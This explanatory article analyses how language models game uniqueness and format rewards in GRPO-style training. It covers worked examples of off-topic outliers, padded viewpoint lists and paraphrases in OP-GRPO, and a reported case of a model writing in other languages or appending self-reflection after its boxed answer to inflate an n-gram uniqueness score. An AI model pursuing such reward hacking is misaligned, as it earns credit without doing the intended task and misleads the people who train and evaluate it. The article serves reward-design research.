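# How language models game uniqueness and format rewards in group-based training

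## How group-based training pays for difference and for format

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. In the group-based form now common for language models, a trainer samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares each score with those of the rest of the group. The score nearly always includes correctness or some other measure of quality. Designers often also reward responses for differing from the others in the group and for following a required layout. Both rewards have sensible purposes, but a model can earn either one without achieving what it was meant to encourage.

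### Policies, groups and advantages

The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Sampling from it repeatedly for the same prompt produces a *group* of responses, which vary because each draw is random. The best-known method for learning from such groups is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models using GRPO with 16 responses per question. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls group-relative methods the default way to finetune language models with reinforcement learning.

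In one training step, the trainer picks a prompt and samples $G$ responses, and a program or another model gives each response a reward $r_i$. The trainer then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's own. The result is that response's *advantage*:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction has a larger effect. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and usually penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither changes the sign of an advantage. Because advantages are relative to the group, a mediocre response becomes more likely if the rest of its group is bad, and a good response becomes less likely if the rest is excellent. If all the responses in a group score the same, their advantages are zero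 and the policy learns nothing from them.

The original GRPO formula has one more step, a division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, sort three popular methods by how they treat the standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO skips the division, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, argues for skipping the division. When a question is so easy or so hard that nearly every response gets the same score, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it gives that question extra weight.

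### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving, or while harming, what the designer meant it to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first defined this formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the measured reward a proxy, and say that a proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. One of their examples of reward hacking is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

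*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different test, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy used for comparison. This threshold is useful but strict for the rewards discussed here. A model that leaves its reasoning tags empty may lose no accuracy, but it is still rewarded for reasoning it did not write down, and the looser wording covers that case.

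### Why designers pay for difference

Training for correctness alone narrows a model's answers, partly because right-or-wrong rewards don't favor variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that always gives one correct answer scores exactly as well as a policy that spreads itself over all of them. Sampling then favors solutions that are already common. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a solution with a small early lead appears in more groups, receives more reinforcement, and then appears even more often. A rare solution eventually stops appearing in the samples, and training can then no longer reinforce it.

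Researchers measured how training affected diversity on problems with many valid solutions, using a program that checks each response and identifies which solution it reached. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the diversity of correct solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five kinds of problem. The worst case was Python programming, where the model solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

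Narrowing a model's range of answers is a disadvantage whenever a user can take several tries. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a run on a 14-billion-parameter model in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. This is a modest loss from one run, but the trained model was more reliable on a single try and solved fewer problems when given 64.

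The loss of variety is easier to see in open-ended tasks. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model four times to name one store to try for a leather wallet, and it answered Amazon every time. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, rewarding only quality. Its average number of meaningfully distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

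A *uniqueness reward* gives a response credit for differing from the rest of its group. Some designers multiply a response's quality score by its distance from the others in the group, some add a bonus for each response it differs from, and some give extra reward to answers that are rare within the group.

### Why designers pay for format

Format credit has a more practical origin, because a program must find the answer before it can check it. Guo and colleagues required the final answer to a mathematics problem in a marked box so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. They also gave a separate *format reward* for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags, which makes the reasoning easier to read and analyze later. The total reward was the sum of the accuracy and format rewards, weighted equally.

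Tool use needs the same kind of structure, because software has to extract the tool call from the surrounding text. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a tool-calling task where the format reward is 1 if the output has every required field in the right order and 0 otherwise. A separate correctness reward scores the tool call itself. A format reward of this type would be just as high if the tags contained a wrong answer or nothing at all.

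### Four ways to measure difference

A uniqueness reward needs a way to decide whether two responses differ, and four are common. *Word overlap* counts the words or short word sequences that a response shares with others in its group. *Embedding distance* uses a model to turn each response into a list of numbers and treats the distance between two lists as a difference in meaning. An *equivalence classifier* is a model trained to judge whether two responses say substantially the same thing. A *language model judge* is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions for deciding whether responses differ.

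Word-based measures take little compute, but d'Aliberti and colleagues note that they can count a rewording as a new solution. Using a second model to judge difference takes more compute for every response, and the reward is then only as good as that model's judgment.

Different measures of diversity can also give conflicting results for the same policy. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost more than half of its distinct answers, its score for varied four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, so a designer tracking word overlap would hardly have noticed the loss. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), plain GRPO halved a Qwen model's embedding diversity on grade-school mathematics problems, from 0.032 to 0.016. A variant that favors unlikely responses raised it to 0.100, about three times the untrained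 model's figure, but scored lower than plain GRPO on varied word sequences (0.244 against 0.291).

### A group of four

Suppose a policy gives four responses to a question. Three are correct and nearly identical, and the fourth is off-topic. Let correctness be 1 or 0, and let uniqueness be the share of the other responses that a response differs from. Li and colleagues compute uniqueness this way, using their equivalence classifier. Each correct response differs only from the off-topic one, so its uniqueness is 1/3. The off-topic response differs from all three others, so its uniqueness is 1.

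We now combine the two components in two ways, by adding them with a weight of 2 on uniqueness and by multiplying them. The advantages below are not divided by the standard deviation.

| | Each correct copy | Off-topic response |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0 |
| Uniqueness | 1/3 | 1 |
| Correctness + 2 × uniqueness | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Advantage (group average 1.75) | −0.08 | +0.25 |
| Correctness × uniqueness | 0.33 | 0 |
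| Advantage (group average 0.25) | +0.08 | −0.25 |

With addition, the update makes all three correct answers less likely and the off-topic one more likely. The weight is to blame. For a general weight $w$, a copy earns $1 + w/3$ and the outlier earns $w$, so the outlier wins whenever

$$w > 1 + \frac{w}{3}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > 1.5$$

At a weight of 1, the signs are correct (+0.08 for each copy, −0.25 for the outlier), and at 1.5 all four advantages are zero. This threshold falls as the group grows. With $G - 1$ copies and one outlier, it is $(G-1)/(G-2)$, or about 1.07 for a group of 16, so a weight of 1.2 that is safe with four responses would be unsafe with 16.

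Dividing by the standard deviation makes the threshold sharper. In this group the advantages become −0.58 and +1.73 for every weight above 1.5, so a weight of 1.51 pushes the policy toward the off-topic answer as hard as a weight of 10. The division generally inflates small gaps, so Li and colleagues dropped it. Their uniqueness method produced 5.49 distinct answers on NoveltyBench without the division and 3.35 with it.

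The additive reward correctly favors a group of four different correct answers, which would earn 3.00 each, more than any other group could. But training can only reinforce what the policy samples, and a policy that can produce only one correct answer must either repeat it or give wrong answers. If it always repeats the correct answer, it averages 1.00 (correctness 1, uniqueness 0). If it produces new nonsense every time, it averages 2.00. Correctness alone ranks these two policies in the opposite order, so the additive reward and correctness are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

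Multiplication removes the incentive because a wrong answer receives no reward, however unusual it is. It still rewards the originality the designer wanted. If the fourth response had been correct by a different method, it would have received 1.00 and the copies 0.33 each, giving it an advantage of +0.50. A *quality gate* has a similar effect because it gives the uniqueness credit only to responses that pass a test of correctness or quality. In the example, adding a gate to the additive reward leaves the copies at 1.67 and drops the outlier to zero.

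In practice the gap between adding and multiplying can be small. Li and colleagues chose to multiply, mainly because the two scores were on different scales and the larger could swamp the other. When they put both scores on a common scale and added them, the model gave 5.23 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 for multiplication, and its win rate on a standard test of response quality was 53.2%, compared with 55.2%. Addition can work with a sensible weight, but it fails at some weight, and the arithmetic above shows that this weight need not be large.

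Multiplication also doesn't correct a faulty measure of difference. Suppose one of the three copies is a rewording, and the measure wrongly counts it as different from the other two. Its uniqueness rises to 1 and theirs to 2/3. Under multiplication, the reworded copy gets an advantage of +0.42 and each plain copy gets +0.08, so training most strongly reinforces a change of phrasing.

Format credit changes the advantages only when some responses miss it, but the effect can then be large. If all four responses in the original example get one extra point for correct tags, the additive rewards become 2.67 and 3.00. The group average also rises by one point, to 2.75, so the advantages stay at −0.08 and +0.25. If one of the correct copies leaves out its tags, however, its advantage is −0.83, the lowest in the group, while the off-topic response with correct tags gets +0.50.

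These calculations use the simplest version of the method. Some designers, including Liu and colleagues, normalize each reward component separately before adding them. Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting the group average biases the update whenever a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group.

### Three exploits

The example contains the three exploits found in the documented cases. One is *surface variation*, a change of wording, language, length or layout that leaves the substance the same. It works when the measure of difference is too shallow. Another uses *outliers*, responses unlike the rest of their group. Some outliers are original and deserve the credit, but wrong, off-topic or broken ones also receive it when uniqueness can outweigh correctness. This follows from the formula, but whether a real policy drifts toward bad outliers also depends on how often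 it samples them, so finding out requires a training run.

*Structure without substance* means output that has the required tags or template but nothing useful inside. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give a short example in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, from a model they trained on correctness plus a bonus for brevity. Asked for the remainder when a large power of 46 is divided by 21, the model skipped the working and returned a boxed 1 instead of the correct answer, 4.

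## A model trained to list many viewpoints, with coverage, uniqueness and format in one reward

Many questions have no correct answer that a trainer could check. If a user asks whether to lend money to a friend who never repaid the last loan, a good response might set out several views without choosing one. Rewarding such a response requires a substitute for correctness, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) uses a list of reference viewpoints for each question. Its method, OP-GRPO, applies GRPO with separate rewards for coverage of the reference list, for uniqueness and for format.

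"OP" stands for Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question and no unreasonable ones. This is a different aim from matching how common each answer is in a population.

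OP-GRPO rewards including reasonable answers but doesn't penalize including unreasonable ones. Most of the weaknesses in its formula come from this missing penalty.

### The required output and the reference viewpoints

The model is prompted for a structured analysis and opinions on a topic, but isn't told to list viewpoints. It has to respond with two blocks, each inside its own tags. The first block contains the core perspectives, and every entry begins with "In the perspective of" and a name such as "Personal freedom", followed by an explanation. The second block summarizes the list in ordinary paragraphs for the user.

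Fu and colleagues first taught the model this layout with supervised training on about 16,000 examples. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the paragraphs in those examples. The researchers then ran GRPO on 12,000 questions with no length limit.

The reference viewpoints come from ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations for which a language model wrote the relevant values, rights and duties and human annotators assessed them. Of 31,028 situations, 16,123 had at least one redundant viewpoint, often because a legal objection and a moral one made the same point. Fu and colleagues removed the repeats and had Qwen3-14B write new viewpoints for some of the lists left with fewer than five. This raised the share of situations without repeats from 48.0% to 90.8%. The "human perspectives" that OP-GRPO rewards are therefore mostly text that a model wrote and people checked.

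### The three rewards

The total reward is a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{cov}} + R_{\text{uniq}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

For coverage, a similarity model compares every entry in the core perspectives with every reference viewpoint. A matching procedure then works through the scores:

1. Discard every score below 0.70.
2. Find the highest remaining score and pair that entry with that reference.
3. Remove both from the matching, and repeat until no scores remain.

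Fu and colleagues call this mutual-best matching, because the highest remaining score is always the best available to both the entry and the reference. Matches are one-to-one, so a vague entry can't count for several viewpoints, and five paraphrases of one viewpoint can't count as five viewpoints.

The procedure can undercount matches when two references are close in meaning. Suppose one entry scores 0.90 and 0.80 against two references, and another scores 0.85 and 0.50 against the same two. The procedure pairs the first entry with the first reference and leaves the second entry unmatched, although pairing each entry with the other reference would have matched both.

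The coverage rate is the share of references with a match, and the reward rises with it in steps:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{matched references}}{\text{all references}}, \qquad R_{\text{cov}} = \begin{cases} 0 & r_{\text{cov}} = 0 \\ 0.3 & 0 < r_{\text{cov}} < 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 \le r_{\text{cov}} < 0.4 \\ 0.9 & 0.4 \le r_{\text{cov}} < 0.6 \\ 1.2 & 0.6 \le r_{\text{cov}} < 0.8 \\ 1.5 & r_{\text{cov}} \ge 0.8 \end{cases}$$

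Covering four references out of five earns as much as covering all five. With ten references, the last two are worth nothing.

The uniqueness rate is the share of entries that don't repeat another entry, and its reward also rises in steps:

$$r_{\text{uniq}} = \frac{\text{entries that are not repeats}}{\text{all entries}}, \qquad R_{\text{uniq}} = \begin{cases} 0.3 & r_{\text{uniq}} = 1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 < r_{\text{uniq}} < 1 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 < r_{\text{uniq}} \le 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

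To score uniqueness, the program compares each entry only with the other entries in the same list, not with other responses in the group. If all the responses to a question listed the same five distinct viewpoints, each would earn full uniqueness credit. The other responses matter only afterwards, when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. OP-GRPO therefore encourages variety within an answer but doesn't stop the model from giving the same varied answer every time. Because no response's reward depends on the other responses, the bias that Gao and colleagues proved for group-dependent rewards doesn't arise here.

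A response gets format reward for putting tags around the two blocks, following the template in the list, and reusing the names of the perspectives in the summary. Following the template adds at most 0.05, whatever the entries contain. That is a sixth of one coverage step, so a model can't increase its total reward by giving up coverage to follow the template more closely.

The format reward could still determine the update when the other rewards tie, which is common because they change in steps. Suppose four responses have equal coverage and uniqueness, and one of them misses the 0.05 for following the template. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, that response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each, the same magnitudes as in the earlier group of four.

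### The similarity model

Both coverage and uniqueness depend on judging whether two sentences express the same viewpoint. Small off-the-shelf embedding models tend to rate two sentences on the same topic as similar even if they take different sides, so Fu and colleagues finetuned one, paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2, on 15,328 triplets collected while cleaning the dataset.

Each triplet has an anchor sentence, a second sentence with the same viewpoint and a third with a different one. In one example, the anchor says that a killer has the right to a fair trial before going to jail. The matching sentence calls for a fair and just trial. The contrasting sentence is also about the killer's rights, but says society may be justified in limiting them. Training moves the anchor closer to the matching sentence and further from the contrasting one.

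Fu and colleagues tested the model on questions with known references. They paraphrased some of the references by hand and checked whether the matching procedure linked each paraphrase to its source, counting a question as correct only if every link was right. The finetuned model with mutual-best matching reached 94.4% accuracy. Removing the finetuning lowered accuracy to 90.9%, and removing the matching procedure as well lowered it to 72.8%. The best language model judge they tried, Qwen3-8B, reached 81.6% and took about 16 times as long per question.

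The average accuracy of 94.4% covers two kinds of test. Accuracy was 99.0% when the response had no more entries than there were references, and 86.7% when there were three references and three to five entries. Accuracy was therefore lower on long lists, which a policy would write if it were padding its answers. The test used careful paraphrases of real viewpoints, so it gives little information about text a policy has learned to write because the similarity model scores it highly.

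Fu and colleagues also chose the 0.70 threshold because it gave the best accuracy on this kind of test, which slightly inflates the headline figure. The effect is small, since thresholds of 0.69 and 0.71 gave 93.8% and 93.4%. They don't report the threshold at which two entries count as repeats.

### Scoring three invented responses

The earlier question about lending money to a friend might have five references: loyalty to friends, financial prudence, fairness, compassion, and honesty about the old debt. Three invented responses show different ways a model might try to earn the reward.

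The *honest list* has five distinct entries. Four match references, and the fifth, about the effect on the lender's family, is reasonable but missing from the reference list.

The *paraphrase list* also has five entries, but all restate loyalty to friends. Their wording varies just enough to keep every pair under the threshold for repeats.

The *padded list* has the same four matching entries as the honest list, followed by six off-topic entries that follow the correct template. One off-topic entry might begin "In the perspective of Astronomy" and explain the tides.

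| | Honest list | Paraphrase list | Padded list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| References matched | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Coverage reward | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Entries counted as repeats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniqueness reward | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Template credit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.85 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Advantage (group average 1.55) | +0.30 | −0.60 | +0.30 |

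The remaining format credit is left out because all three responses would earn it equally. The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

The paraphrase list passes the uniqueness check but still scores poorly. Matching is one-to-one, so only one of the five entries can match the loyalty reference, and the other four have nothing to match. The list would have lost another 0.30 if the uniqueness check had caught the repeats, but the low coverage alone makes it a poor strategy.

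The padded list earns the same reward as the unpadded one, so the update makes both more likely by the same amount. Off-topic entries don't reduce coverage, because its denominator is the number of references. They don't reduce uniqueness either, since an entry about the tides is unlike anything else in the list. The list also keeps its credit for following the template.

A tie doesn't push the policy toward padding, but small changes to the example would. Suppose the honest list's fifth entry had repeated one of the first four. Its uniqueness rate would be 4/5, for a uniqueness reward of 0.10. Adding an irrelevant entry about the tides would dilute the repeat, raising the rate to 5/6 and the reward by 0.10, to 0.20. Deleting the repeat would raise the reward by 0.20 instead, but the policy has to discover that option by sampling it.

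The incentive to guess is more serious. An extra entry can add a match but never remove one, so a policy that can't reliably predict which viewpoints are on the reference list can raise its reward by listing more candidates. The main risk is that the new entry repeats an old one. In a list that ends up with six or more entries, the first repeat lowers the reward by 0.10, while reaching the next coverage step raises it by 0.30. An extra guess is therefore worthwhile whenever its chance of reaching the next step is more than a third of its chance of being a repeat. This favors long lists of plausible viewpoints over lists of nonsense, since nonsense never matches anything.

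Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, warn that a system can look more pluralistic just by generating more views, including unsupported ones. They recommend measuring *validity* alongside coverage:

$$\text{validity} = \frac{\text{generated viewpoints that match a reference}}{\text{all generated viewpoints}}$$

The honest list has a validity of 0.8 and the padded list 0.4. Multiplying coverage by validity would give 0.64 for the honest list, 0.32 for the padded list and 0.04 for the paraphrases, which is the order a designer would want. But validity also penalizes the honest list for its entry about the lender's family, a reasonable viewpoint that the reference list omits. A strict validity term would teach the model to stay within the references. Wu and Bodhwani note that these depend on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged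 them.

### What happened in training

Fu and colleagues report one case of gaming, in a run without the uniqueness reward. After about 20 training steps, responses in that run kept getting longer, while their length stabilized in the run with the uniqueness reward. They describe the growth as a form of reward hacking, in which the model inflated its output to raise coverage.

Their measurements on Qwen2.5-3B at several strengths of the uniqueness reward support this explanation. The agreement scores come from a separate model that checks how well the output supports the references.

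| Coverage weight : uniqueness weight | Agreement, 5 references | Agreement, 10 references | Uniqueness, 5 references | Uniqueness, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| 5 : 1 (the chosen ratio) | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| 1 : 1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Without the uniqueness reward, the longer responses agreed with the references no better than the shorter ones and contained more repetition.

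A small uniqueness reward can limit list length because longer lists contain many more pairs. Five entries form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of counting as a repeat, a list of five would get full uniqueness credit 90% of the time, a list of ten 64% and a list of twenty 15%. Off-topic entries on unrelated subjects would be largely unaffected by this limit because they don't resemble each other.

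Too much weight on uniqueness is also harmful. Moving from 5:1 to 1:1 raised uniqueness by about one point but lowered agreement with the references by more than ten. Fu and colleagues conclude that strong pressure for uniqueness moves the model away from real human perspectives. The scores don't show how this happened. Under the formula, the model could raise its uniqueness rate by adding distinct but irrelevant entries or by writing a very short list, since a single entry has a rate of 1.

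Fu and colleagues report no gaming when all three rewards are in place, and they say they did not observe the model using invalid formats as a strategy. The claim that a padded list would succeed is therefore an inference from the formula, and no published run shows the model writing about the tides.

The paper's sample outputs show some signs of guessing. One question, about playing video games when there is no work to do, has five references, but the trained model listed ten perspectives. All ten are on topic, and some may be good viewpoints that the references omit, but at most five can have earned coverage credit.

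In another sample, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay its victims, the model lists 13 perspectives for ten references. "Right to property" and "Duty not to steal" are separate entries, although both are reasons not to take something without permission. Fu and colleagues removed this kind of overlap from the training data. "Right to privacy" appears in both samples, and in the second it has little to do with the question. Two selected examples can't show how common these patterns are, but they are consistent with an incentive to list familiar values and rights because some might match a reference.

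### The unrewarded summary

The user is meant to read the summary, but the coverage and uniqueness rewards apply only to the list before it. The summary affects the reward through its tags and its reuse of the perspectives' names. A summary that named every perspective without explaining any would earn the same reward as a thoughtful one.

Fu and colleagues checked whether improvements in the list carried over to the summary. They scored summaries from successive checkpoints and found that agreement with the references kept rising while their length stayed stable. This is partly because the model writes the summary after the list, so a better list gives it better material. GRPO also applies one advantage to the whole response, so a good list reinforces whatever summary came with it. The earlier supervised training had already taught the model to write summaries that reflected their lists,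 and the reward did not favor abandoning that habit.

The transfer from the list to the summary is imperfect. In the sample about the corrupt government, the list has an entry on equality, but the summary never mentions equality by name. The coverage reward would be the same if it did.

The finetuned Qwen2.5-3B writes a list of perspectives and then a summary, and its reported average length of 327 tokens covers only the summary. Fu and colleagues compare this with an average of 897 tokens for GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI that they prompted to give several perspectives, and present the difference as evidence that OP-GRPO produces concise answers. The user does read a shorter answer, but because the model has to write the list first, the saving in generated text is smaller than the comparison suggests.

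### Results, and how independent the tests were

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They compared the trained models with the same models under different prompts, with larger models, and with Modular Pluralism, a system in which Qwen3-14B combines viewpoints from six specialized models.

The main test used a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The average score below is the mean estimated probability of support, as a percentage. The pass rate is the share of questions on which the mean probability exceeded 0.33.

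| System | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.2 | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 25.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted for several perspectives | 34.0 | 47.3% |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with OP-GRPO | 43.9 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B with OP-GRPO | 45.6 | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 78.9% |

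The gains are large, and the inference model is separate from the similarity model used in training, so the models hadn't simply learned to get high scores from one model. Performance still depended heavily on the quality of the similarity model. On questions with five references, Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.6 with the full method, 42.0 without finetuning the similarity model, 39.4 without mutual-best matching, and 30.1 without either.

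The test's content was less independent, because its questions and references came from the same dataset as the training material. The OP-GRPO models had therefore practiced producing viewpoints of the required kind. The prompted models' instructions suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, while most references are values, rights and duties. An informative response about the history of a problem might match very few of them. Some of the OP-GRPO models' advantage probably comes from having learned what kind of viewpoint this dataset contains.

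The lead over Modular Pluralism also depends on the test. With a different inference model, Qwen2.5-3B with OP-GRPO still scored well above it on questions with five references (43.1 to 31.4), but the two were nearly level on questions with ten (25.8 to 26.0).

These agreement scores measure support for the references, so none is well suited to detecting padding. Ratings by a general-purpose judge are more useful. GPT-5.4 rated responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The Llama model with OP-GRPO averaged 4.65 and Qwen2.5-3B averaged 4.54, compared with 4.40 for Modular Pluralism and 4.20 for GPT-OSS-20B. Summaries full of irrelevant material would be unlikely to score this high, although a judge might well reward a long list of plausible viewpoints for its depth.

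Fu and colleagues also used an outside benchmark with its own questions, from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It measures the share of distinct viewpoints that a response represents. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 people in the United States about responses to 60 questions and found that eight existing language models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Their automated version of the benchmark ranked models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.88.

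The original automated judge estimates whether a person would feel that the whole response represents their view. This can favor a response that takes a single side, so Fu and colleagues changed the instructions to have the judge check whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. They acknowledge that this measures something different. The change suits a model that lists many viewpoints, but it also penalizes extra ones less. The 0.88 correlation with human judgments applies to the original instructions, and scores under the new ones aren't comparable with the 0.35 to 0.41 range.

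## Rewarding new word sequences in mathematics, and the language switching that followed

OP-GRPO relied on a similarity model that Fu and colleagues had finetuned for the purpose. Counting the word sequences that responses share takes much less computation, and Li and colleagues tested whether it would work as well in their own method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING). They still multiplied quality by uniqueness, but replaced the equivalence classifier with a count of four-word sequences. In mathematics, the policy then often earned its uniqueness reward by writing in other languages or by adding remarks about the problem.

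### How extra text raises the reward

The reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i = c_i \times \frac{\text{distinct four-word sequences that appear only in response } i}{\text{all four-word sequences in response } i}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, so the rest of the response has no effect on $c_i$.

Multiplication removes the credit for wrong answers, but a model can still raise a correct response's share of new sequences without changing the mathematics. Suppose a correct response has $n$ sequences, $u$ of which appear in no other response. Adding $m$ new sequences after the answer changes the share from $u/n$ to $(u+m)/(n+m)$, which is higher whenever $u < n$.

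The gain is largest for solutions that closely resemble the others, so the standard solution, which the policy samples most often, benefits most. If a solution has 200 sequences and the model adds 100 new ones, its share of new sequences rises from 0.20 to 0.47, or from 0.80 to only 0.87. The added text has to keep changing, because a repeated sentence counts every time in the denominator but only once in the numerator.

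Switching language can raise the share of new word sequences further, because it replaces the text that responses have in common instead of adding to it. A solution in Spanish has few word sequences in common with the same solution in English, but the boxed answer is identical. This works only while the language is rare in the group, because if every response switched to Spanish, they would share sequences again.

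Here are four invented responses to one problem:

| | Plain solution | Same solution plus remarks | Same solution in another language | Wrong answer in new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-word sequences | 200 | 320 | 200 | 200 |
| Found in no other response | 80 | 200 | 180 | 190 |
| Share | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Advantage (group average 0.48) | −0.08 | +0.14 | +0.42 | −0.48 |

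The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. The wrong answer becomes less likely, as intended, but so does the plain correct solution. The bias that Gao and colleagues proved for group-dependent rewards also applies here.

### What the trained model wrote

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, on 10,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each. They report that the model often hacked the reward by writing in a different language or reflecting on the problem's difficulty.

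Their published example is a response to a three-dimensional geometry problem. The model boxes 8 as its final answer, then continues under several headings. It reviews the awkward parts of the solution and criticizes its choice of axes. Under "What I Learned", it describes new confidence in using the Pythagorean theorem in three dimensions. It then predicts what similar problems might involve, perhaps even four dimensions, and finally rates the problem's difficulty for the AMC 8, an American contest for younger students.

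None of this can change the boxed answer. Much of it is specific to this problem and solution, so few of its four-word sequences are likely to appear in another response.

The example fits the formula well, but Li and colleagues offer little evidence of how the behavior arose. They give no counts for either behavior and no example of the language switching, and they don't say whether the model wrote such text before training or after training with plain GRPO. Untuned models often keep writing past the end of an answer, so the reward may have strengthened an existing tendency. The mathematics runs also had no penalty for drifting from the original model, which might have limited the behavior.

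### The effect on accuracy

The researchers tested the models on four sets of competition problems, sampling 256 responses to each problem. The table gives averages over the four sets, as percentages.

| Qwen3-4B-Base | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.32 | 50.17 |
| Plain GRPO (correctness only) | 23.40 | 53.42 |
| Correctness × new four-word sequences | 22.49 | 54.46 |
| DARLING (correctness × classifier's uniqueness) | 26.91 | 61.04 |

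Compared with plain GRPO, the word-sequence reward lowered pass@1 by 0.91 points and raised pass@128 by 1.04. Both differences are small for one training run. Three of the four sets have only 30 problems each, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On the fourth, OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems, the word-sequence reward did worse than plain GRPO on both measures, and its pass@128 of 67.47 was below the untrained model's 71.11.

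The main drawback of the word-sequence reward was that it produced almost none of the improvement that DARLING got from a better measure of difference. DARLING used the same multiplication and scored 3.51 points higher than plain GRPO on pass@1 and 7.62 points higher on pass@128.

Training still made the model much more accurate, so the run would not count as reward hacking under the strict test in *Correlated Proxies* if the comparison is with the untrained model. It does count under the looser definition, because the model earned credit meant for different solutions by writing text with no mathematical content.

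*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), a later paper on reasoning, also suggests that lexical diversity is not a useful target for exploration. Its method trains two policies. One receives a bonus for novelty, and the other learns from the first one's shortest correct solutions. Over repeated rounds, the second policy became more accurate, and its solutions became more varied in meaning but less varied in wording.

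### Open-ended chat

The same measure worked better in chat. Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real users, using a reward model's score instead of correctness. On the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, a language model judge compared the trained models' answers with those of a reference model. NoveltyBench measured how many of ten sampled answers were distinct.

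| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval win rate, unadjusted | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 32.6% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Plain GRPO (quality only) | 48.7% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 66.5% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 65.3% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

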